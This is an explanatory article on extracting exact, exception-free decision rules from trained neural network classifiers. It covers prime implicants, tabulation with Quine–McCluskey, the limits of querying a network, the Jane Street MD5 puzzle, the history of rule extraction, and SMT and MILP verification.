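# Extracting exact decision rules from trained neural networks by exhaustive querying and formal proof

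## What is an exact decision rule of a neural network?

An exact decision rule of a neural network is a statement of the form "whenever these conditions on the input hold, the network gives this label" that has no exceptions within a stated range of inputs. The study of such rules is called formal explainability or logic-based explainability. Its central notion, the prime implicant, comes from W. V. Quine's work in the 1950s on simplifying logical formulas, and researchers began applying it to trained classifiers around 2018. Better-known explanation methods, such as LIME and Anchors, sample a classifier's behaviour and generalise from the sample. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of the field, the worst drawback of these methods is that their explanations can be unsound, meaning that the classifier does not behave as described.

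The networks at issue are narrow classifiers, which assign one of a few fixed labels to inputs made up of a fixed list of features. A feature is one input variable. In a digit recogniser each pixel is a feature and the labels are the ten digits; in a clinical risk model the features might be age, blood pressure and some laboratory values, and the labels "high risk" and "low risk". Training sets the network's numerical parameters, and after training they stay put, so the same input always gets the same label. A trained classifier is therefore a function in the mathematician's sense. In principle, as Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, point out, one could write it out as a table with a row for every possible input. A decision rule is a claim about that table. (Whether the labels are correct is a separate matter. A risk model that labels every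 patient under 40 "low risk" obeys an exact rule, however many of those patients fall ill.)

### One neuron and its eight inputs

A network consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A step activation outputs 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The more common ReLU outputs the sum if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. If there are several labels, the network usually has one output neuron for each, and its answer is the label whose neuron has the highest output.

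*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a single neuron with a step activation and three binary inputs, A, B and C. The weights are 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 and the bias is −0.52, so the neuron outputs 1 exactly when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. The inputs have only eight possible combinations, so the neuron's full truth table can be checked by hand.

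| A | B | C | 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

Two rows have A = 1 and C = 0. Their sums are 1.15 and 2.10, both above the threshold, so the output is 1 whatever the value of B. "If A = 1 and C = 0, the output is 1" is therefore an exact rule. "If A = 1, the output is 1" is also a decision rule, but it isn't exact because it fails in one of the four rows where it applies. In that row, A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1, so the sum is only 0.10 and the output is 0.

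The weights no longer appear in the rules. A neuron with weights 1, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 1 has the same eight outputs, so it has the same rules. Rules of this kind describe a network's output for each input but not the arithmetic that produces it.

### Sufficient sets and contrastive sets

Often someone wants an account of one particular decision. Take the input A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, which gets the label 1. A sufficient set for this input is a set of features that, held at their present values, fix the label whatever the other features do. In symbols, with f for the network, x for the input and S for the set of features, S is sufficient when the following holds:

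for all x′ in the domain: if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x′) = f(x).

The features outside S may take any combination of values. Starting from A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, changing either A or B alone leaves the output at 1, but changing both makes it 0. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that two features can each be irrelevant alone but critical together, so one cannot test features separately and then release all the harmless ones at once.

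The set of all features is always sufficient, so the useful sets are the minimal ones, from which no feature can be dropped without losing sufficiency. The input A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 has three minimal sufficient sets, {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. To check that a sufficient set is minimal, it is enough to try removing each feature on its own rather than test every subset. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so if any smaller subset were sufficient, the set would also stay sufficient after removing some single feature.

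A minimal sufficient set is not always a smallest one, meaning one with the fewest features of any sufficient set. The three-input neuron doesn't show the difference, because all its minimal sets contain two features. Suppose instead that the weights were 2, 1 and 1 and the threshold 2. When all three features equal 1, {A} is sufficient, and so is {B, C}. The set {B, C} is minimal because neither B nor C can be dropped, but it is twice the size of {A}. Every smallest sufficient set is minimal, however, as *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) notes.

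A contrastive set is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed, while the others stay fixed, so that the network gives a different label. For the original neuron, the input A = 1, B = 0, C = 0 has two contrastive sets, {A} and {C}, because flipping either feature changes the output from 1 to 0. Its only minimal sufficient set is {A, C}. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that each minimal sufficient set is a minimal set that includes at least one feature from every contrastive set, and that the same holds with the two kinds of set swapped.

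At least one change to the features in a contrastive set flips the output, but not every change has to. For example, at A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, the set {A, B} is contrastive because setting both features to 0 flips the output, even though setting only A to 0 leaves it unchanged.

### Rules about one decision and rules about the whole network

A prime implicant is a pattern of fixed binary inputs that forces the network's output to one value, but no longer does so if any one of those inputs is allowed to vary. It is defined for the network as a whole, whereas a sufficient set is defined for a particular input. The three-input neuron has six prime implicants, three for each output value.

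- Output 1: A = 1 and B = 1; A = 1 and C = 0; B = 1 and C = 0.
- Output 0: A = 0 and B = 0; A = 0 and C = 1; B = 0 and C = 1.

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) explains how minimal sufficient sets relate to prime implicants. A minimal sufficient set for an input, together with the values of its variables, is a prime implicant that the input matches. The input A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 matches all three patterns for output 1, so it has three minimal sufficient sets. The input A = 1, B = 0, C = 0 matches one pattern, so it has one. Someone with the full list of prime implicants, which can be derived mechanically from a truth table, can therefore read off the minimal sufficient sets for any input, whereas explaining one decision gives only part of the list.

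The six patterns also form a complete rule set, a set of exact rules that together cover every input in the domain. A rule set can be complete even if some of its rules are not minimal. Shi and colleagues write the neuron's behaviour as a formula that amounts to three rules for output 1: C = 0 and A = 1; C = 0 and B = 1; and A, B and C all 1. These rules are exact and cover all four inputs with output 1, but the last is not minimal, because A = 1 and B = 1 suffice without C.

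A complete rule set can also leave out prime implicants. For example, a classifier might output 1 when X and Y are both 1, or when X is 0 and Z is 1. These two rules cover every input with output 1. But Y = 1 and Z = 1 also force the output to be 1, whatever X is. When all three features are 1, "because of Y and Z" is therefore a valid explanation that the two rules omit. Darwiche and Hirth point out that such covers are useful for computation but may give incomplete explanations.

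The literature uses "global" in different senses. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* uses it for a prime implicant of a label, as opposed to an explanation of one input. Bassan and colleagues use it for a set of features that is sufficient at every input in the domain, which is a much stricter requirement. For the neuron, only the full set {A, B, C} meets this requirement, since each feature changes the output at some input.

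### The domain, and rules that hold only nearby

An exact rule is exact relative to a domain. With three binary features the domain is obvious, and with measurements like blood pressure somebody has to choose it. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, work through a small ReLU network with three features x₁, x₂ and x₃, each between 0 and 4. It has two hidden neurons,

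h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃) and h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃),

and it gives the label c₁ whenever h₁ is at least 4h₂. At the input (1, 1, 3) the label is c₁, and {x₁, x₃} is a minimal sufficient set. With x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3, h₁ is 5 and h₂ is the amount by which x₂ exceeds 4, which within the domain is always zero. Let x₂ run up to 6, though, and the rule breaks, because beyond 5.25 the label switches to c₂. Neither the network nor the input has changed. Only the domain has.

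A rule's conditions can also allow a range of values for a feature. For the same network, the rule "If x₁ lies between 1 and 4 and x₃ between 3 and 4, the label is c₁" is exact and covers many more inputs than a rule that fixes these features to single values. The rule "If x₁ + x₃ is at least 4, the label is c₁" is also exact and covers even more inputs, but its condition combines two features.

One can also deliberately shrink the domain to the neighbourhood of a single input. A distance-restricted rule is guaranteed only while the free features stay within a distance epsilon of their original values. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines it by adding that limit to the condition for sufficiency. In the paper's example, three features range over all real numbers, the classifier gives label 1 when x₁ lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁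 is at least x₂ + x₃, and the input is (1, 1, 1). Over the whole domain all three features are necessary, since moving any one of them far enough changes the label. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes and epsilon is 1, however, {x₁} is sufficient by itself, because with x₁ held at 1 the sum x₂ + x₃ can reach at most 3, which is below 4.

Which features must be fixed depends on epsilon. By the same inequality, no feature needs fixing when epsilon is at most 0.5, fixing x₁ alone is sufficient when epsilon is above 0.5 and up to 2, and all three features are necessary again above 2. Depending on epsilon, an explanation that names one feature and an explanation that names three can therefore both be correct about the same decision. *VeriX* (2022), which describes a method for computing distance-restricted explanations of images and other inputs, treats an epsilon at which no feature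 needs fixing as too small for a meaningful explanation.

The main reason to accept the narrower guarantee is that it is easier to get. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes the trade-off as giving up global validity for explanations that existing tools for checking a network's robustness can compute. The proof is no weaker, but it covers fewer inputs, and a reader who sees only the list of features can't tell which guarantee applies.

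### Many names for the same objects

Research groups arrived at these notions separately and gave them different names. Shih, Choi and Darwiche introduced the minimal sufficient set in 2018 as the "PI-explanation" (PI stands for prime implicant), and Darwiche and Hirth renamed it the "sufficient reason". Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, arrived at it through abduction, the search for hypotheses that would explain an observation. The term "abductive explanation" (AXp) is now common. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, state that the three names correspond.

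| Object | Names in the literature |
|---|---|
| Sufficient set, minimal or not | weak abductive explanation (Huang and Marques-Silva); sufficient reason (Bassan and colleagues) |
| Minimal sufficient set | PI-explanation; sufficient reason (Darwiche and Hirth); abductive explanation, AXp (Ignatiev and colleagues) |
| Smallest sufficient set | minimum explanation (Boumazouza and colleagues); cardinally minimal sufficient reason (Bassan and colleagues); shortest sufficient reason (Darwiche and Ji) |
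| Contrastive set | contrastive explanation, CXp (Ignatiev and colleagues); necessary reason (Darwiche and Ji) |
| Prime implicant of a label | global abductive explanation (*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*) |
| Distance-restricted minimal sufficient set | ε-AXp (Huang and Marques-Silva); optimal robust explanation (*VeriX*) |

Some of these names shift meaning from paper to paper. Darwiche and Hirth define a "sufficient reason" as minimal, but Bassan and colleagues do not. The meaning of "necessary reason" has changed more. In 2020 it meant a decision's only sufficient reason, so the neuron's input A = 1, B = 0, C = 0 has the single necessary reason "A = 1 and C = 0". By 2022 it meant a contrastive set, and the same input has two. Boumazouza and colleagues call distance-restricted abductive explanations simply "abductive explanations".

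### Three questions to put to a network

There are three ways to check whether a rule is exact or to discover rules. The simplest is a membership query, which means running the network on one chosen input and reading its label. The term comes from the theory of learning by queries, where a learner reconstructs an unknown function by querying an oracle. Here the network can serve as the oracle. A membership query requires no access to the weights, and it determines one row of the table.

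A proof request goes to a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property of a network for all inputs in a region or to find a counterexample. To test whether a set of features is sufficient, one fixes those features, lets the others vary over the domain, and has the verifier check whether the label can change. For the three-input neuron, a verifier would prove that "A = 1 and C = 0" is sufficient. For "A = 1" alone, it would return the counterexample A = 1, B = 0, C = 1. The verifier needs the network's weights because it analyzes the network's arithmetic rather than just running the network.

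An equivalence query tests whether a whole rule set agrees with the network on every input. If it doesn't, the reply includes a counterexample, an input on which the two differ, as *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries* (2018) describes for logical formulas. Suppose the proposed rule set is that the neuron outputs 1 when C = 0 and at least one of A and B is 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. The counterexample is A = B = C = 1, for which the proposal gives 0 but the neuron outputs 1. Adding the rule that the neuron outputs 1 when A = 1 and B = 1 corrects the proposal, so the next equivalence query returns yes.

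Confirming that a rule matches the network on every input is the hardest part, because it requires either running the network on every input or a proof. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) includes a theorem that anything efficiently learnable exactly with membership and equivalence queries is also efficiently learnable from membership queries and random examples, if the learned rule only has to be, with high probability, approximately right. Rules learned this way may have exceptions.

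## What does asking about every input achieve, and when does it become impossible?

If a network's features are all binary, one can run it on every possible input and record each label. The resulting truth table determines every exact rule that holds for the network, and a method logicians and engineers developed in the 1950s to simplify logic circuits can extract these rules mechanically. This works well for a network with 16 features but is infeasible for one with 60.

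### From a truth table to rules

The standard method is the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which Quine devised and the engineer Edward McCluskey extended in 1956. It works as follows for a network with n binary features.

1. Query the network on all 2ⁿ inputs and group the inputs by label.
2. Within a group, look for pairs of inputs that differ in exactly one feature. Merge each pair into a pattern that leaves this feature free, marked with a dash.
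3. Merge pairs of patterns in the same way if their dashes are in the same places and they differ in exactly one fixed feature. Repeat until nothing more merges.
4. The patterns that never merged with another are the prime implicants. Select enough of them to cover every input in the group.

With the values of A, B and C written in order, the three-input neuron from the previous section outputs 1 for 010, 100, 110 and 111, and 0 for 000, 001, 011 and 101. Three pairs merge in each group.

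| Output | Inputs merged | Pattern | Rule condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 and 110 | 1–0 | A = 1 and C = 0 |
| 1 | 010 and 110 | –10 | B = 1 and C = 0 |
| 1 | 110 and 111 | 11– | A = 1 and B = 1 |
| 0 | 000 and 001 | 00– | A = 0 and B = 0 |
| 0 | 001 and 011 | 0–1 | A = 0 and C = 1 |
| 0 | 001 and 101 | –01 | B = 0 and C = 1 |

Within each group, the dashes are all in different places, so merging stops after one round. The selection step keeps every pattern because each covers at least one input that no other does. For example, only 1–0 covers 100.

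The algorithm finds every prime implicant. If a pattern forces the label 1 and has a free feature, fixing that feature at 0 and at 1 gives two smaller patterns that also force the label 1. Once the algorithm has found both, it merges them into the larger pattern. Since it starts with all the individual inputs labeled 1, it eventually builds every pattern that forces that label. A pattern fails to merge exactly when freeing any one of its fixed features would make the pattern cover an input labeled 0, which is the definition of a prime implicant.

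The selection step, however, can discard prime implicants. For the previous section's classifier with features X, Y and Z, merging finds the patterns 11–, 0–1 and –11, and selection drops the third. Stopping before this step keeps every minimal sufficient set. Finding the smallest selection is computationally hard, so programs for large tables often use a reasonably small one, which still gives exact rules.

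*Exact and Approximate Rule Extraction from Neural Networks with Boolean Features* (Mereani and Howe, 2019) applies the method to a security classifier. The network labels text entered into a web application as benign or as a cross-site scripting attack, which inserts hostile code into a web page. Its 16 features record whether the text contains items such as "alert", a question mark or a curly bracket. Of the 65,536 possible inputs, the network labelled 41,549 malicious and 23,987 benign. Minimisation condensed the benign inputs into 2,560 rules, and any input that matches none of them is labelled malicious. The rules reproduce the network exactly, so they must also misclassify the 53 of 24,096 test scripts that the network got wrong.

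Mereani and Howe gave up exactness for their main network, which had 34 features, and tabulated only the 16 highest-ranked ones. For each row of the table, they filled in the other 18 features from 1,024 training scripts, queried the network on each combination, and recorded the most common label. The resulting 2,488 rules classified 99.90% of the test scripts correctly, against 99.88% for the network. Both figures measure accuracy against the scripts' true labels, so they don't show how often the rules and the network disagree.

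They used training scripts because filling in the features at random worked badly, as random combinations didn't resemble the inputs the network was likely to meet. Unrealistic combinations also complicate exact rules. A rule that is exact over all 2³⁴ inputs has to hold even for combinations that no real script would produce, and it may need extra conditions just to handle them. If the analyst knows that certain combinations are impossible, the algorithm can treat them as "don't care" rows and give them whichever label allows a larger merge. For example, if four features encode which of four regions a customer lives in, no customer has a 1 in two of them. The simplified rules are then exact for all the inputs that can occur.

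### How the numbers grow

Each extra binary feature doubles the number of inputs and triples the number of possible patterns, since a pattern can fix the feature at 0, fix it at 1 or leave it free.

| Binary features | Inputs (2ⁿ) | Time at a million queries a second | Possible patterns (3ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.07 seconds | 43 million |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 18 minutes | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |
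| 34 | 17 billion | 4.8 hours | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 36,500 years | 4.2 × 10²⁸ |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more features in the same time. A digit recogniser that reads 28 × 28 black-or-white pixels has 784 features and about 10²³⁶ possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens each.

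By this estimate, Mereani and Howe could have queried their 34-feature network on every input with a fast enough implementation. Theirs took five and a half days to make about 67 million queries and minimise the result, an average of roughly 140 queries a second. But the merging step would still have been a serious obstacle, because there can be far more patterns than inputs.

A network can have far more prime implicants than possible inputs. Consider a network with 30 binary features that outputs 1 when between 10 and 20 of them are 1. It needs only two hidden neurons, one that activates when the count reaches 10 and another that activates when it reaches 21. Any pattern that fixes ten features at 1 and ten at 0 is a prime implicant, because it forces the output to be 1 and releasing any of the twenty features removes that guarantee. There are 30!/(10!)³ such patterns, or about 5.6 trillion,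 which is about 5,000 times the number of possible inputs. No function of 30 binary features can have more than about 31.5 trillion prime implicants. For n features, the maximum is between 3ⁿ/n and 3ⁿ/√n, up to constant factors.

Even one neuron can have an unmanageably long list of prime implicants. If a neuron has 31 binary inputs with equal weights and outputs 1 when at least 16 of them are 1, then any 16 inputs set to 1 make up a prime implicant, and there are about 300 million ways to choose them. To avoid such lists, some extraction methods use "M-of-N" rules, which apply when at least M of N listed conditions hold. For this neuron, the single rule "at least 16 of the 31 inputs are 1" is just as exact as the 300 million simple rules it replaces.

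### Features with many values

Tabulation requires a finite list of values for each feature, which some numerical features have. Age in whole years has about a hundred values, and an ordinary greyscale pixel has 256. A 32-bit number, the usual format for measurements inside a network, also has finitely many values, but one such feature multiplies the size of the table by as much as 32 binary features do.

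The usual remedy is binning, which divides a feature's range into a few intervals. If the network receives only the bin, such as "high blood pressure", a table of all the bins covers every input the network can distinguish, so its rules are exact. If the network receives the actual measurement and the analyst tries one typical value from each bin, the table covers only a sample of the possible inputs.

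The small ReLU network from the previous section shows how testing only some inputs can suggest a false rule. Its three features range from 0 to 4, and it gives the label c₁ whenever 2x₁ + x₃ is at least 4 × ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃). Suppose an analyst tests each feature at 1, 2 and 3. Of the 27 combinations, 26 get the label c₁, including all 18 in which x₁ is 2 or 3. These results fit the rule "if x₁ is at least 2, the label is c₁", but the rule fails at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 4 and x₃ = 0, where 2x₁ + x₃ is 4, the ReLU term is 8, and the label is c₂. Testing more values would narrow the gaps between test points, but to rule out exceptions within those gaps, the analyst would need more information, such as a limit on how fast the network's output can change.

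### Why a clever choice of queries doesn't help

Querying only some of the inputs a rule covers, however well chosen, cannot confirm the rule from labels alone.

Suppose a rule holds that a certain pattern forces the label 1, and the pattern leaves k binary features free, so that it covers 2ᵏ inputs. An investigator has queried the network f on all of these inputs except one, x*, and the answer was 1 every time. Now let g be a function that gives label 0 at x* and agrees with f everywhere else. Every query so far would have had the same answer from g. If f(x*) is 1, the rule is exact for f, but it is false for g. An investigator who declares the rule exact at this point would have declared the same thing about g, and would have been wrong. Choosing each query in light of the earlier answers makes no difference, because those answers are the same for both functions. Confirming the rule therefore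 takes all 2ᵏ queries. (Refuting a false rule can take just one.)

It might seem that g is an artificial function that no network would compute. But if f is a network with one hidden layer, adding one neuron to that layer is enough to turn it into g. Let m(x) be the number of features, out of n, on which the input x agrees with x*. The new neuron computes

ReLU(m(x) − (n − 1)),

which is 1 at x* and 0 at every other binary input. With a large enough weight on its connection to the output, the neuron flips the label at x* and has no effect anywhere else.

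Even with random queries, an investigator has to query half of the 2ᵏ inputs to have an even chance of finding a single exception that is equally likely to be at any of them. Random queries can show that exceptions are rare, which is a weaker claim than that none exist.

Unlike many results about the difficulty of computational problems, this one doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as P not being equal to NP. It counts queries rather than steps of computation, so a faster algorithm can't reduce the number required. The only way to need fewer queries is to know something about the network besides its labels.

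Knowing which direction each feature moves the output can reduce the number of queries. A feature is monotone if raising it can move the output in only one direction. In the three-input neuron, raising A or B never changes the output from 1 to 0, and raising C never changes it from 0 to 1. Testing the rule "If A = 1 and C = 0, the output is 1" therefore takes only one query, with B at its least favourable value, 0. The output there is 1, so it must also be 1 when B = 1. The rule "If A = 1, the output is 1" fails because the output is 0 in the worst case, B = 0 and C = 1. With 40 free features, one worst-case query replaces about a trillion ordinary ones. Checking that none of the rule's conditions can be dropped takes one more query per condition. The argument about g no longer applies, because g would output 0 at an input at least as favourable as one where it outputs 1, and a monotone function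 can't do that.

A single neuron with a step activation is always monotone in every feature. A network with hidden layers often isn't, because a feature may raise the output through one hidden neuron and lower it through another. Queries can't confirm monotonicity without covering nearly the whole table, so it has to be established from the weights or from the way the network was built. Monotonicity also doesn't shorten the list of rules. The neuron with 31 equal weights is monotone but still has 300 million prime implicants for output 1.

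### A network that hides its answer

A network built by the trading firm Jane Street shows how little outputs can reveal. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* explains that the firm designed it by hand, as a puzzle, to output 0 for almost every text. Solvers received all the weights and one sample input, "vegetable dog", which gives 0, and had to work out what the network did. The network has 2,721 layers and reads up to 55 characters, according to a solver's write-up, *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026).

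Someone who queried it with a billion random texts would almost certainly get a billion zeros, just as they would from a network that always outputs 0. Even a solver who knew that the right text had 13 characters, all lower-case letters or spaces, would still have about 4 × 10¹⁸ candidates to try. That would take about 128,000 years at a million queries a second.

Jane Street's account follows a university student called Alex, who started with the weights of the last two layers. These layers compare sixteen whole numbers from earlier in the network with sixteen stored numbers. For a computed number v and a stored number x, they calculate

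ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1),

which is 1 if v equals x and 0 if it doesn't. The network adds up the sixteen results and subtracts 15, so the output is positive only if all sixteen numbers match. Reading two layers had given Alex an exact condition for a positive output. The remaining problem was to find a text that met it.

Alex first tried general-purpose solvers. He turned the network into an integer program, a set of linear constraints on whole numbers, and simplified it from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver did not finish. He then restated the problem for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. After a day it had reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000, but it got no further. With access to the weights, a proof can cover inputs that were never queried, but the computation can still be too hard.

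Alex finally made progress by guessing how the designers had thought. He reasoned that a good puzzle would need a function that is hard to run backwards, and he noticed that the layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks. Both suggested a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a fixed-length fingerprint. He ran some texts through the network and compared the second-to-last layer with the fingerprints from common hash functions. MD5 matched. The sixteen stored numbers were therefore the fingerprint of the answer, and Alex could search for the answer without running the network. The puzzle contained hints that the answer was a pair of English words. A list of the 10,000 most popular words was too short, but a longer one produced "bitter lesson", the title of an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton.

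However, Alex found that the network gives the wrong MD5 fingerprint for texts longer than 32 characters, because of a bug that Jane Street had not intended. The network matches MD5 perfectly on shorter texts, so testing only those would not have revealed the error.

Solving the puzzle didn't produce a complete rule set either. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* states that "bitter lesson" is the only input that passes, but this is almost certainly false. There are roughly 2²⁵⁶ strings of up to 32 bytes and only 2¹²⁸ MD5 fingerprints, so on average each fingerprint belongs to about 2¹²⁸ strings. Alex understood the network well enough to describe it neuron by neuron, but still couldn't have listed every input it accepts.

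### The first decade of rule extraction

Both approaches, asking for labels and reading weights, go back to the late 1980s. At the time, AI programs that could justify their advice were usually expert systems, which applied if-then rules written by people. Neural networks learned from examples and had no explicit rules to explain their outputs. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 81 methods for extracting such rules from networks. It dates the first to 1988 and describes a surge of work in the 1990s, followed by a decline and a recent revival.

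Saito and Nakano (1988), in *Medical diagnostic expert system based on PDP model*, presented a diagnostic network at a conference in San Diego. As Kamruzzaman and Hasan (2010), in *Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks*, describe it, Saito and Nakano treated the network as a black box, changing its inputs and observing the effect on its output. Taha and Ghosh (1999), in *Symbolic interpretation of artificial neural networks*, made this kind of probing systematic with BIO-RE, short for Binarized Input-Output Rule Extraction. BIO-RE converts every input to 0 or 1, tabulates the network's outputs and minimises the table, so it is essentially the procedure at the start of this section. It works on any kind of network, but its rules are exact for the original network only if the inputs were binary to begin with. (TREPAN, a well-known method from 1996, uses queries to grow an approximate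 decision tree instead.)

Other researchers used the weights. In 1988 Gallant proposed using a network as the knowledge base of an expert system. His program, MACIE, generated if-then rules to justify its conclusions, although its knowledge base was only a matrix of integers.

Levey's patent from the early 1990s, *Neural network having expert system functionality*, describes something close to the modern idea of a minimal sufficient set. Levey defines a "conclusion" as a decision that no combination of values for the unknown inputs could change. To recognise one, the system calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron could take, layer by layer, given the known inputs and an assumed range for each unknown one. If even the lowest possible output is above the decision threshold, the decision is a conclusion. The system then looks for "minimal premises" by treating the known inputs as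 unknown, one after another, starting with the least influential, until the conclusion no longer holds.

Levey's example is a network that approves or declines loans from 13 numerical features. For one applicant with two values missing, the system could infer that the loan should be approved, and it needed 10 of the 11 known values to do so. It could also generate general rules by searching combinations of values, with each feature either unknown or set to low, medium or high. Thirteen features give 4¹³ combinations, about 67 million. One resulting rule lists six values that guarantee approval whatever the other seven features are.

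"High" in a rule means a single number, such as the point three-quarters of the way up the feature's range, so these guarantees don't cover other high values. The bounds can also be too wide, because the calculation lets each hidden neuron take its extreme value independently of the others. Suppose two hidden neurons both compute x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0, but the calculated bounds are −1 and 1. Levey's system can therefore miss a true conclusion, though it never declares a false one within the assumed ranges. Its minimal premises may also include an unnecessary feature, because the search stops at the first failure without trying the remaining features.

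Another way to use the weights was to search for rules one neuron at a time. *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) introduced the KT algorithm, which finds both rules that confirm a conclusion and rules that exclude it, and tested it on a network that detected wind shear from infrared sensors. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* describes a simple version of the idea called SUBSET, which searches for sets of connections whose weights are enough to activate a neuron. In the three-input neuron, A and B together contribute 2.10. Even if C subtracts 1.05, the sum stays above the threshold of 0.52, so "A = 1 and B = 1" is a rule. A alone contributes 1.15, which C could reduce to 0.10, so a rule based on A alone needs the extra condition C = 0. After finding rules for every neuron, the search chains them into rules that lead from the network's inputs to its output.

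This saves a lot of work if each neuron has few connections. If a neuron has many, the search can again become too large, because n binary inputs give up to 2ⁿ sets to search, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out. Chaining also assumes that every hidden neuron is either fully on or fully off. When that is only roughly true, the rules can be wrong. Suppose two hidden neurons each output 0.6, and the next neuron adds them and activates at 1.5. Rounding each output to 1 gives a sum of 2, which would activate the next neuron, but the actual sum is 1.2, which would not.

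Sebastian Thrun's 1993 validity interval analysis needed no such rounding. It assigns an interval of possible values to every neuron and narrows the intervals using linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value that a set of linear constraints allows. To test a rule, the method restricts the inputs to those that meet the rule's conditions and the output to the opposite label. If the constraints contradict each other, no input that meets the conditions can receive the opposite label, so the rule is proved without any queries. If no contradiction appears, the rule remains undecided, because the intervals may be too wide to expose one.

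## How is one minimal sufficient set proved for one decision?

Modern verifiers can settle rules that Thrun's validity interval analysis left undecided. They split the problem into cases until every case ends in a contradiction, which proves the rule, or until one case produces a counterexample. With such a verifier, a simple loop finds a minimal sufficient set for any decision, using one verifier call per feature.

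### Turning a network into constraints

A verifier tests a rule by searching for an input that breaks it. It encodes the network's arithmetic, the domain and the rule's conditions as constraints, then adds the constraint that the network's label differs from the rule's. If no input satisfies all the constraints, they are unsatisfiable and the rule has no exceptions. Any input that does satisfy them is a counterexample.

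The weighted sums inside a network are linear equations, so they need no translation. A ReLU isn't linear, but it has two linear pieces. If a neuron's weighted sum is a and its output is h, then one of two cases holds:

- a ≥ 0 and h = a (the neuron is active), or
- a ≤ 0 and h = 0 (the neuron is inactive).

The three-feature network from Kolárik and colleagues has h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃) and h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃), and it assigns the label c₁ whenever h₁ is at least 4h₂. The input (1, 1, 3) gets the label c₁. To test whether x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 are enough to force this label, the verifier fixes both, lets x₂ range from 0 to 4, and adds the constraint h₁ < 4h₂, which represents the opposite label. The first neuron is always active because 2x₁ + x₃ is never negative, so h₁ is 5. The second neuron may be active or inactive, which leaves two cases to check.

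- If it is inactive, h₂ is 0, and the opposite label requires 5 < 0.
- If it is active, h₂ is x₂ − 4, and the opposite label requires 5 < 4(x₂ − 4), which means x₂ > 5.25. But x₂ is at most 4.

Both cases are impossible, so the rule is exact. Two short calculations have covered infinitely many values of x₂. (With more than two labels, the last constraint says that at least one rival output beats the original one.)

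A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, so a verifier can't simply work through them all. Verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid doing so.

### Three kinds of verifier

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver divides the work between two programs. A SAT solver chooses which neurons are active, and an arithmetic solver checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. If they don't, the arithmetic solver returns a group of choices that cannot all hold, and the SAT solver never tries that group again. In the example, "h₂ is active" leads to a contradiction by itself, so in a larger network the solver could discard every combination that includes it.

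Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) gives each ReLU a variable z that must be 0 or 1. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, use the following constraints, where L and U are the lowest and highest values that the weighted sum a can take:

h ≥ a, h ≥ 0, h ≤ a − L(1 − z), h ≤ Uz.

If z is 1, the first and third constraints make h equal to a. If z is 0, the second and fourth make h equal to 0. The solver first allows z to be any number between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program it can solve quickly. If even this relaxed problem has no solution, the rule is exact. Otherwise the solver may have to try z = 0 and z = 1 separately.

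The relaxed problem proves more when L and U are close together. Over the whole domain, the weighted sum for h₂ ranges from −8 to 4. With those bounds, the relaxed version of the example has a spurious solution, x₂ = 4, z = 2/3 and h₂ = 8/3, although the real network gives h₂ = 0 there. Fixing x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 narrows the range to between −4 and 0, so the neuron's output is always 0 and the solver doesn't need z. Gomes and colleagues recalculate the bounds for each set of fixed features. Sometimes the bounds alone prove the rule. Otherwise, they often eliminate some of the binary variables before the MILP solver starts.

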